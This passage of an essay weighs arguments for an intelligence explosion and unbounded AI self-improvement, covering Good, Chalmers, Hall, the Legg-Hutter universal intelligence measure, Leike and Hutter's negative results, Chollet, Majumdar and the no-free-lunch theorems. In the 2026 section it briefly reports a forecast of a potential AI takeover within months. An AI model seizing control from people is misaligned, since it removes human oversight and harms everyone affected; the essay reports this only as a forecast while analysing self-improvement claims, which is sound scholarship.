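# Can intelligence exist apart from particular tasks and data? The premise behind claims of unbounded AI self-improvement

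## What does the claim of unbounded self-improvement assume about intelligence?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements to itself make it better able to improve itself further. The simplest case would be a program that writes a better version of itself, which then writes a better version still. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where artificial intelligence got its name, already listed self-improvement among seven topics for study.

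People who expect a great deal from AI self-improvement often speak of an "intelligence explosion". In September 2026, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world is not ready for one. Some people use the phrase to mean improvement that goes well past human ability and then stops. Unbounded self-improvement is a stronger claim, that the process never levels off. Critics reply that this claim treats intelligence as something a system has apart from particular tasks and data. Whether this assumption, called the independence premise, matters depends on which of the two claims is being made.

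### Good's argument

The argument behind the phrase dates from 1965 and comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good needed only three sentences for this. With the unstated steps filled in, and pushed as far as the unbounded claim requires, the argument runs:

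1. Intelligence is a quantity. Systems have more or less of it, and a machine can have more than any person.
2. Designing intelligent machines is one of the uses of intelligence.
3. A system with more intelligence produces better designs, including designs for machines more intelligent than itself.
4. Nothing stops the cycle.
5. Therefore intelligence rises from generation to generation without limit.

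Good committed himself to less than this. His definition does not strictly need a scale of intelligence, since a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity ranks higher however the activities are weighted. A scale becomes necessary with the next machine, because there must be some standard for calling it "even better". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes Good to assume an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. That is the natural reading, though the cycle could start even if "better" meant only "better at designing machines".

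Good also did not claim that the cycle has no end. He concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind", and in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he added only that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument as premises that can be checked one by one. In *The Singularity* (2010), he uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, shortages, unwillingness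 or active prevention.

The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++, which is argued by induction. The first machine more intelligent than its makers exceeds them by some amount δ. If every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. The claim that every machine can do this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

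How far intelligence rises depends heavily on that thesis. In Chalmers's own example of how it might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is better than the one before, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. With a steady 10% gain per generation, it passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th machine. If a hundredfold rise is enough for superintelligence, the conclusion still holds even if the thesis fails at the 50th. Chalmers allows for this by letting the thesis cover a limited class of systems and a limited number of generations.

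Chalmers also accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite growth, and concludes that machines might go "far beyond human capacity" in a relatively short time. His later *The Singularity: A Reply* uses the same definition, a rapid rise to intelligence far above human levels. So the best-known philosophical defence of the intelligence explosion does not defend unbounded self-improvement.

The independence premise enters through the measuring. Chalmers assumes, to begin with, a measure that "assigns an intelligence value to arbitrary systems". A system goes in and a number comes out. The tasks that the system will face and the data from which it learned are not among the inputs. (He notes a further awkwardness: if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean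 by "far more intelligent".)

Chalmers knows that many researchers reject the idea of a single quantity called intelligence, and he offers a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on it. This version requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G explodes and H rises too, unless something prevents it.

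This strengthens the argument, because it no longer depends on one general ability behind all the others. But the argument still relies on the independence premise, because it treats G as a number that belongs to a system on its own. Programming ability is always ability at some range of programs, and the program that the tenth machine has to write may be nothing like the ones used to measure the first machine's ability.

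In a footnote, Chalmers classes resource shortages among the defeaters, which are unfavourable circumstances that keep a system from using a capacity it has. But he concedes that the line is blurry, and that a shortage could also be treated as showing that the system never had the capacity. Much of the argument about self-improvement is over the same question applied to data, which is whether a machine without the right data has an ability it can't use or doesn't have the ability at all.

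### Tasks and data in a spam filter

A spam filter is a simple example of how a learned program depends on a task and data. Its task is to sort incoming messages into wanted and unwanted. A learning program works out the sorting rules from training data, say 10,000 old messages that users have marked as one or the other. The users act as a verifier, which is anything that can tell a better output from a worse one. Since they have already sorted the old messages, the filter is useful mainly for its generalisation, which means sorting new messages correctly.

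Generalisation depends on where the examples came from. Each message is a small task, and the filter's task distribution is all the messages that might reach a given inbox, with the probability of each. If the 10,000 examples are a fair sample from that distribution, they are representative data, and what holds for them also holds, within sampling error, for future messages. But if the examples came from a law office and the filter is used in a pharmacy, where legitimate mail contains drug names, it may throw away half the pharmacy's orders even though its code hasn't changed. This difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift.

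Even representative data fit more than one rule. Suppose that every spam message in the sample contains the word "prize" and comes from an unknown address, and that no wanted message has either feature. A rule about the word and a rule about the address fit the sample equally well, but they classify a friend's message about winning a prize differently. The sample doesn't determine which rule to use, so the learner must bring a preference of its own, called its inductive bias, perhaps for rules about words or for rules about senders. Hall writes that the faster and more effective the learning, the stronger the bias, and the stronger the bias, the more it limits the generality of what the system can learn.

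Suppose the filter can now improve itself by rewriting its own learning code and keeping each rewrite that sorts the inbox better. Perhaps for a while each version is also better at finding the next rewrite. Eventually the filter sorts every message correctly, or as many as anyone could from their contents, and it stops improving because no version could do that job better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes the same point about checkers, which has a complete solution that no amount of intelligence can improve on. He concludes that intelligence is not "a standalone value" and is measured by the problems it solves.

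### The strong form and the weak form

The independence premise has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, intelligence works whatever the task, environment or data. It is hard to see how this could be literally true. If a sender tosses a fair coin to decide which messages are spam, and gives no sign of the result, a cleverer filter would do no better because there is nothing to learn.

In its weak form, the premise is that a system can be capable across a very wide range of tasks that share the regularities of our world. Junk mail, medical notes and contracts seem unrelated, but people write all of them, in languages with grammar, about things that have causes and prices. A learner whose inductive bias suits such regularities might do well at many tasks, including some its designers never had in mind, without being any good at predicting coin tosses. It would still depend on data,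 but it would not have to start from nothing on each task.

(Other writers use the same two adjectives for other distinctions. Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement "strong" to set it apart from ordinary optimisation, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing for himself in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), separates weak from strong recursion, which are two ways in which a technology can improve itself.)

### Hall's question about a threshold

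Good assumed that the cycle, once started, keeps going. Hall asked what would have to be true of a learning system for that to happen, and took the general-purpose computer as his model. Above a fairly low threshold of complexity, a computer is universal, meaning that it can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit". The claim of unbounded self-improvement is that such a level exists.

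He argues that neither a machine's ability to build its equal nor its speed would settle the question. If people can build a machine of human intelligence, that machine can presumably build another of the same intelligence, but this does not imply growth. Doing the same things faster does not in itself enable a machine to do more kinds of things.

Hall cites evidence against a threshold for runaway self-improvement. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it, and individual humans do not show runaway self-improvement either. Decades of learning programs, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, looked promising and then "ran out of steam". Sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the hope that some program would keep improving. There is also a theoretical argument that a universal learner is impossible, because any learner needs an inductive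 bias and a useful bias narrows what it can learn.

Hall supports the other side with a theorem and some analogies. The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry out the procedure, so Hall calls the result only suggestive, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations. One analogy is evolution, which by the logic of the bootstrap fallacy should have stopped at single-celled life but continued past it.

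Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most compelling. A single scientist gets stuck in a way of thinking, but the community tries out many, and sooner or later somebody has a bias that "matches the structure of some part of reality". Hall uses this to answer the argument from inductive bias, and he concludes from it that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

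The example is a good answer to the claim that bias makes broad learning impossible, but it is weaker support for unbounded improvement. Solomonoff's procedure finds regularities only where they exist, so it can't predict coin tosses. Science also depends on telescopes, laboratories and observations that can show a theory is wrong, as well as on intelligence. Hall's evidence that science has no upper bound is that none is in sight, but that would also be true if there were a bound and we were far below it. The example supports only the weak form, and only when intelligence is combined with a great many experiments.

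Hall himself thought that unlimited feedback would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. One of his reasons now looks weaker. In 2007 he called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of the field, but *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that by 2026 Anthropic was claiming that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code.

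### Which form the argument needs

The weak form of the assumption about intelligence seems to be enough for improvement that is very large and then stops. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. Throughout, the machines work on one family of tasks (writing learning programs, running them and seeing which do better) in a world whose regularities don't change. In this version of the argument, they can have the data, computers and experiments they need. Some of the improvement might not even require smarter machines. Hall estimated from Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power per dollar, that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast, which is fast enough to take a college course in ten minutes.

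The weak form does not guarantee unbounded improvement, because the gains might shrink, as in the series that ends 21% up. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument and bases his case against an intelligence explosion on doubts about this sort of growth.

Unbounded improvement needs considerably more:

- The proportionality thesis has to hold for every generation, or at least fail so gently that the gains still add up without limit.
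- There must always be something left to get better at. An inbox will not provide that and neither will checkers. Pure mathematics might, since one can always pose a problem with more variables in it, and Yampolskiy reports this as a reason some will give for thinking that intelligence has no upper bound.
- Each machine has to succeed at design problems further and further from anything in the data of its predecessors.

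That last requirement can be met in two ways. Either intelligence does not need representative data, which is the strong form, or the world keeps supplying fresh data, experiments, hardware and energy for as long as the process lasts. The unbounded claim therefore does not strictly require the strong form, but it depends on it when nobody has accounted for those supplies. Even with the supplies, improvement would eventually reach the physical limits on computation that Chalmers and Yampolskiy both accept. The strong form alone would not make improvement unbounded either, since a machine that could learn anything from anything would still be made of a finite amount of matter.

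This makes the claim of unbounded improvement look rather weak, but anyone worried about machines that far exceed people can give up that claim and stay just as worried. Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement includes an absence of diminishing returns, yet he leaves open whether any real system could improve forever. He observes that current systems are probably so far below the physical limits that a process which eventually stopped would still look to us as if it were producing superintelligence.

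### What people claimed in 2026

In 2026, most of those who expected self-improvement to go far did not say that it would go on without limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, though he put full automation of AI research by then at under 50%. He describes the systems he has in mind by the tasks they can do, which are automating AI research or even everything that people do digitally. That range is enormous, but it consists of tasks in this world. He also reports a forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Both forecasts are alarming, but they require only that self-improvement be very large, not unlimited.

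*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noah Smith, 2026) quotes both a forecast and an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which current systems excel, where persistence turns up "a ton of low-hanging fruit". This argument uses the weak form of the assumption, in which ability at one task carries over to another because the two have something in common. It also describes a supply of easy discoveries that is large but finite. The sceptics in Smith's survey mostly dispute how fast progress will be, which requires no view on whether intelligence is independent of tasks.

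Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, disputes the premise. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), he calls it "nonsense" that AIs will start generating better and better AIs by themselves. He argues that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and its hardware and test the results exhaustively in real-world settings. This seems right as an objection to the idea that a mind could improve by thought alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that self-improvement could be very large, because a company that wants its AI to improve can buy the chips and run the tests. The question is then how much the AI would improve as a result.

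Salvaggio's criticism starts from Good's argument, so his target too is an explosion that leaves people "far behind", not one that never ends. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Yampolskiy had met the same puzzle in 2015. He reasoned that the code cannot be the self if each generation replaces most of it, and half-seriously proposed renaming the process "recursive source-code improvement". The answer affects the independence premise. If the self is the model alone, self-improvement means getting better without outside help, and Bentley's objection applies in full. If the self also includes the laboratory, with its data, its chips and the people who check the results, what improves is no longer independent of tasks and data, though it may still improve a great deal.

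## Can intelligence be measured without naming tasks?

Chalmers's argument starts from a measure that assigns any system a number for its intelligence. The most serious attempt to construct one is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They defined intelligence informally as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that definition into a formula. To avoid favouring any tasks, they included every task that a computer could simulate.

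### Legg and Hutter's formula

In this framework, each time an agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. With heavily biased coins, an agent that keeps count will notice the bias and change its guess. The environment includes the rule for giving rewards, so every environment is also a task.

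An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in each environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks each action given everything that has happened so far. The formula ignores what goes on inside it.
- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that no environment pays out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
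- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long, irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter considered a wider class of environments, including ones that no computer could simulate. They rejected it partly because most environments in that class would have little structure for an agent to learn from. So even this very broad measure leaves out most of the environments in which the strong form of the independence premise would have to hold.

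There are infinitely many environments, and it is mathematically impossible to give them all equal weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial can fit all four numbers and continue with 58. This weighting gives the measure an inductive bias towards simplicity, so agents that expect simple patterns will do well on it.

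The ranking is mostly what one would hope for. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, comes top. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

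Nobody can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a test. Legg later worked with Joel Veness on a version that a computer could estimate, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but thought they might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. Such a measure would be hard to accuse of favouring human tasks, but it might not track the abilities people have in mind when they worry about an intelligence explosion.

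### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a reference machine, the computer whose language they use to measure length in bits. If that language had a one-letter command for the whole game of chess, chess would be among the simplest environments, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine the maze has complexity 1 and the card game has complexity 3, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625. Agent B earns 0.5 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game, so it scores 0.3625. On another machine the complexities are reversed, and B scores 0.5125 while A scores 0.1625.

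| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score if the maze is simpler | Score if the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.5125 |

Neither agent has changed, and neither has the maze or the card game.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any environment's complexity. An extra 20 bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a string that needs a million. But the weight halves with each bit, so 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accepted that a change of machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines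 were simple ones. (Elsewhere they had taken care to avoid a discount rate for future rewards, because they wanted a single definition and not a range of definitions that varied with a free parameter. The reference machine brings a free parameter back.)

Eight years later, Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). They describe their results as "entirely negative". Their measure differs from the earlier one only in using discounted rewards and a slightly wider class of environments.

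Their constructions work because a weighting counts as universal as long as it gives every environment some weight, however little. It can therefore put 99.9% of the weight on a single environment and spread the remaining 0.1% over all the others. Leike and Hutter choose an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", with no reward forever. Under this weighting, every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of what they do afterwards.

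The same trick works against AIXI. If the action AIXI takes first leads to minimum reward forever and every other action leads to maximum reward forever, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

They also prove that if one agent does better than another in some computable environment, it does worse in some other environment. Because a weighting can heavily favour any chosen environment, whenever two agents' results differ anywhere, there is a permitted weighting that puts either one ahead.

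AIXI can also perform badly if its starting assumptions come from a badly chosen machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version whose assumptions assign a high probability to "hell", a state with no further reward, if it departs from a given policy. AIXI follows the policy as long as the rewards are tolerable, so it never learns that this assumption is false. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the policy gets a third of them right, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

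Solomonoff induction, the theoretical procedure that Hall cited as evidence that universal learning is possible, is much less vulnerable to a bad reference machine. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Forcing it to explore helps, but Leike and Hutter point out that the known method requires it to try actions it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. Hall's theorem still holds, but it is about a learner that doesn't have to act to get its data.

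### Can a natural reference machine save the measure?

It is difficult to say what a natural machine would be, so the objection that nobody would pick such machines is hard to make precise. Leike and Hutter themselves call the perverse machines unnatural. They report that Markus Müller tried to find a natural one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other, but he failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

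Another idea is to allow only machines that have short translators to and from some trusted machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats Leike and Hutter's objection that this only moves the choice to the trusted machine. The restriction would also let in some bad machines. According to Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that keeps AIXI dogmatic for as long as AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward needs a translator of only about 7 bits in one direction. The length in the other direction depends partly on the policy that AIXI must follow, and a policy like doing nothing has a very short description.

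*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly, rather than to those with short programs. This has the advantage of penalising environments that would take forever to run, but it is another choice of weights and would favour different agents.

I don't think these results show that the ranking is arbitrary in practice.

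Leike and Hutter prove that bad machines exist, but they had to design those machines specially for the proof. Switching between ordinary programming languages might rarely reorder capable agents, as Legg and Hutter expected. But mathematics alone doesn't determine the weights. We reject a machine on which doing nothing leads to heaven because our world does not work like that, which is knowledge about the tasks agents are likely to face.

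### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet makes tasks part of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to a stated scope of tasks and to the system's priors and experience. Priors are whatever the system had before it started to learn, and experience is the practice it has had since. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that Chollet thought AI research lacked a unified definition of intelligence and alternated between two ideas of it, success at specific tasks and flexibility across environments.

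Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after 10 million. If they started with the same priors, the faster learner is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, even though both play equally well. But if its programmers had written the winning strategy into it, its quick success would be little evidence of intelligence. The same is true of Deep Blue's skill at chess, which came largely from its designers.

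Legg and Hutter argue that limits on computing resources are superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But they accept that efficiency with data plays a role, and point out that their formula tests how quickly an agent learns. Their definition is therefore closer to Chollet's than it looks. The main difference is that Legg and Hutter include every computable task and let the reference machine set the weights, whereas Chollet requires the tester to say which tasks count.

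His definition also separates self-improvement that adds skills from self-improvement that makes a system more efficient at gaining them. A system that gets better at programming by practising on more programs has done the first, but not necessarily the second. A critic could fairly say that its intelligence has not exploded. That would do little to reassure anyone worried about what the system can do, because the amount of practice behind a skill doesn't change how useful or dangerous it is.

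Priors and experience are also hard to tell apart. A language model arrives at a new task having trained on an enormous quantity of text. If the text counts as experience, the model looks like a very slow learner, and if it counts as part of the model's priors, the same model may look like a fast one. (Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to test for the ability he had defined.)

### Does *The Relativity of AGI* rule out general intelligence?

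In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to express intelligence's dependence on tasks as a set of theorems. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by nine axioms. The system must succeed at most tasks in its range, learn new ones with limited practice, and use practice on one task to do better at others. It must be able to combine skills, cope with small changes to a task, and pursue high-level goals. It must also benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

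The axioms refer to a task distribution, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. "This system is an AGI" is therefore incomplete without them, just as "the station is on the left" is incomplete without saying which way one is facing. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI without a stated distribution are undefined rather than false.

Since the distribution is already in the definition, proving that it matters doesn't take much. Majumdar picks one task that an agent does well and another that it does badly. He then compares a distribution that puts all its probability on the good task with one that puts it all on the bad task, and sets the pass mark between the two results. The agent passes under one distribution and fails under the other. (The proof does not check axioms such as transfer, which requires an improvement from practice and not just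 a high score.)

This shows that some shifts in the task distribution can change the verdict. But the weak form of the independence premise is about systems that do well across many tasks, and the proof does not compare two broad distributions, since it relies on one that contains only a single task.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy general intelligence, but the theorem he proves is weaker. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of its tasks. Moving 6% of the probability onto a task it always fails will disqualify it. Moving 1% would disqualify it only if it was already close to the limit. An agent that fails 2% of the time would fail at most 3% after that change and still pass.

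A related theorem against universal robustness contains a mistake. According to the theorem, an agent violates the robustness axiom if a change to the tasks harms its performance on any share of them, however small. But the axiom explicitly tolerates some failures, so the last step of the proof works only when the tolerated share of failures is zero.

### What the undecidability theorem assumes

Majumdar claims that no program can certify AGI, and that an AI therefore cannot certify it in itself or its successors. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. According to this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can examine the code of every program and always determine correctly whether it behaves that way. The theorem holds because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop running.

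Majumdar's agents, however, must work within a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each must end within a set time, a checker could in principle run the agent on all of them and count the successes. The question would then be decidable, though answering it might take longer than the age of the universe. With infinitely many tasks, the question could still be undecidable, but that needs a separate argument. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem without showing that it carries over to agents with budgets.

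The theorem also assumes that at least one agent satisfies the axioms and at least one does not. If no agent could satisfy them, certification would be trivial because the answer would always be no. So the theorem cannot be evidence that general intelligence is impossible, since it assumes that some agent has it, relative to the chosen distribution.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would rule out only a certifier that is right about every possible agent, and people could still test a particular one. If a new version succeeds on 900 out of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a distribution, its true success rate on that distribution is very probably within two or three percentage points of 90%. Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve on tasks it can observe, and his objection applies only to self-improvement that depends on internal certification. A laboratory can compare its new model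 with its old one without certifying general intelligence, just as the spam filter could keep whichever rewrite sorted the inbox better.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence without relying on theorems. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary. Suppose someone builds a model by sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting the types and combining the results, and a system scores 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be another, about equally plausible model that gives a very different answer.

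This goes further than Leike and Hutter's result in one respect, because it concerns plausible weightings as well as rigged ones. It is also less secure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not work out two rival models to show how far they would disagree. They also acknowledge that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated, and test scores can help to determine how strong those correlations are.

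Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange" intelligence, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike the "familiar" human ones. In one of their examples, researchers alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program that had labelled it correctly now gets it badly wrong. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

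The argument also applies to impressive results. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not accept this as evidence of broad competence. Even if performance on such puzzles correlates with other abilities in people, it need not in a machine with a very different architecture.

They object to the intelligence explosion on the grounds that a graph of exponential growth needs something on its vertical axis. Without a way to put intelligences in order, they write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". This is a good objection to the first step of Good's argument as set out earlier, which treats intelligence as a quantity. It is weaker against Chalmers's second version, where the vertical axis could show programming ability or some other capacity that helps to build better machines. A system that was excellent at AI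 research but very bad at folding laundry might still improve itself very quickly.

### When the weights don't matter

A third agent, C, earns 0.95 in both the maze and the card game. It scores about 0.594 on either reference machine, ahead of A and B both times. Because C does better than both of them in each environment, it stays ahead under any positive weights, while the order of A and B depends entirely on how much the maze counts.

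Leike and Hutter's proof rules out an agent like C over all computable environments. For any agent, they can construct an environment that punishes it for whatever it does differently from a rival. But such an environment is designed against a particular agent. Among tasks such as writing software, diagnosing illnesses and designing chips, being better at some doesn't guarantee being worse at others. Only testing can show whether one system can lead at most of them.

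Economists face a similar problem with inflation. To build a price index, someone has to decide how much bread, petrol and other goods to put in the basket. Different baskets give different rates of inflation, and no basket is right for everybody. But when nearly all prices rise, almost any sensible basket will show it, so the index's dependence on the basket doesn't mean that only a few prices can have risen. Every intelligence score similarly depends on how tasks are weighted, which is a serious problem for the strong form of the independence premise. The weak form needs only a system that does well under most sensible weightings of the tasks in our world, and none of these results shows that such a system is impossible.

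## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems are older and better-known results related to Leike and Hutter's proof that an agent which beats a rival in one environment must lose to it in another. People often cite these theorems as evidence that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

David Wolpert published the most famous no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. It concerns supervised learning, in which a program sees examples with the right answers and then answers new cases, as the spam filter does. Wolpert proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning programs have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen. If there are only two possible answers, that accuracy is 50%. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimisation, the search for the best option among many.

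A standard way to choose between rival rules is cross-validation, which means holding back some of the training data, testing the rules on it and keeping the one that does best. The opposite method keeps the one that does worst. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Wolpert held that neither method has more justification than the other. He was asking what anyone could prove about the methods without assuming anything about the problems they will face, and he emphasized that he did not mean they work equally well in practice.

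### A spam filter with three senders

Suppose only three people, A, B and C, write to an inbox, and each sends either only spam or only wanted mail. There are eight possible rules for who is a spammer. A spam filter learns whether A and B are spammers and has to guess about C.

Two learners, a copier and a contrarian, use A and B to guess about C. If A and B are alike, the copier guesses that C is like them, and the contrarian guesses that C is different. If A and B differ, both guess that C is a spammer.

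| Is A a spammer? | Is B? | Is C? | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C | Equal weights | Weights favouring simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | yes (right) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
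| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | yes (right) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, every possible learner is right under exactly four of the eight rules. Whatever the filter learns about A and B, exactly two rules still fit, and they disagree about C, so any guess about C is right under only one of them.

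The same proof works for larger problems. If a rule fits the training data, reversing its answer for one unseen case produces another rule that fits equally well. The remaining rules therefore come in pairs, and half of them give the answer yes for that case. With 20 senders there are about a million rules. After the filter has learned whether each of 15 senders is a spammer, 32 rules remain, and 16 of them classify the next sender as a spammer.

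Now suppose simple rules are more likely. The last column gives each of the two rules that treat everyone alike three times as much weight as each other rule. The copier is then right with probability 2/3 and the contrarian with probability 1/3, so the no-free-lunch result no longer applies.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that some uneven weightings still leave all learners performing equally well. If A were twice as likely to be a spammer as not, but A's habits gave no information about C's, every learner would still be right about C half the time. A free lunch requires the cases a learner has seen to carry information about the ones it hasn't.

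The optimisation theorem works in much the same way. Suppose that a company can drill for oil at three sites, and that all eight arrangements of oil and no oil are equally likely. At least one of two wells will find oil in six of the eight arrangements, whichever two sites the company picks. This is true even if the company sees the result at the first site before choosing the second. The theorem bears on self-improvement because looking for a better learning program is also a search.

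The theorem applies only to searches that never try the same place twice. Drilling two wells at one site would find oil in only four arrangements. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares this condition with counting only the errors on unseen cases in supervised learning. *Social Algorithms* (2018) notes that real search programs may break the condition, and that some programs can be better than others in coevolution, where candidate solutions evolve in response to one another.

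### Hume's problem of induction

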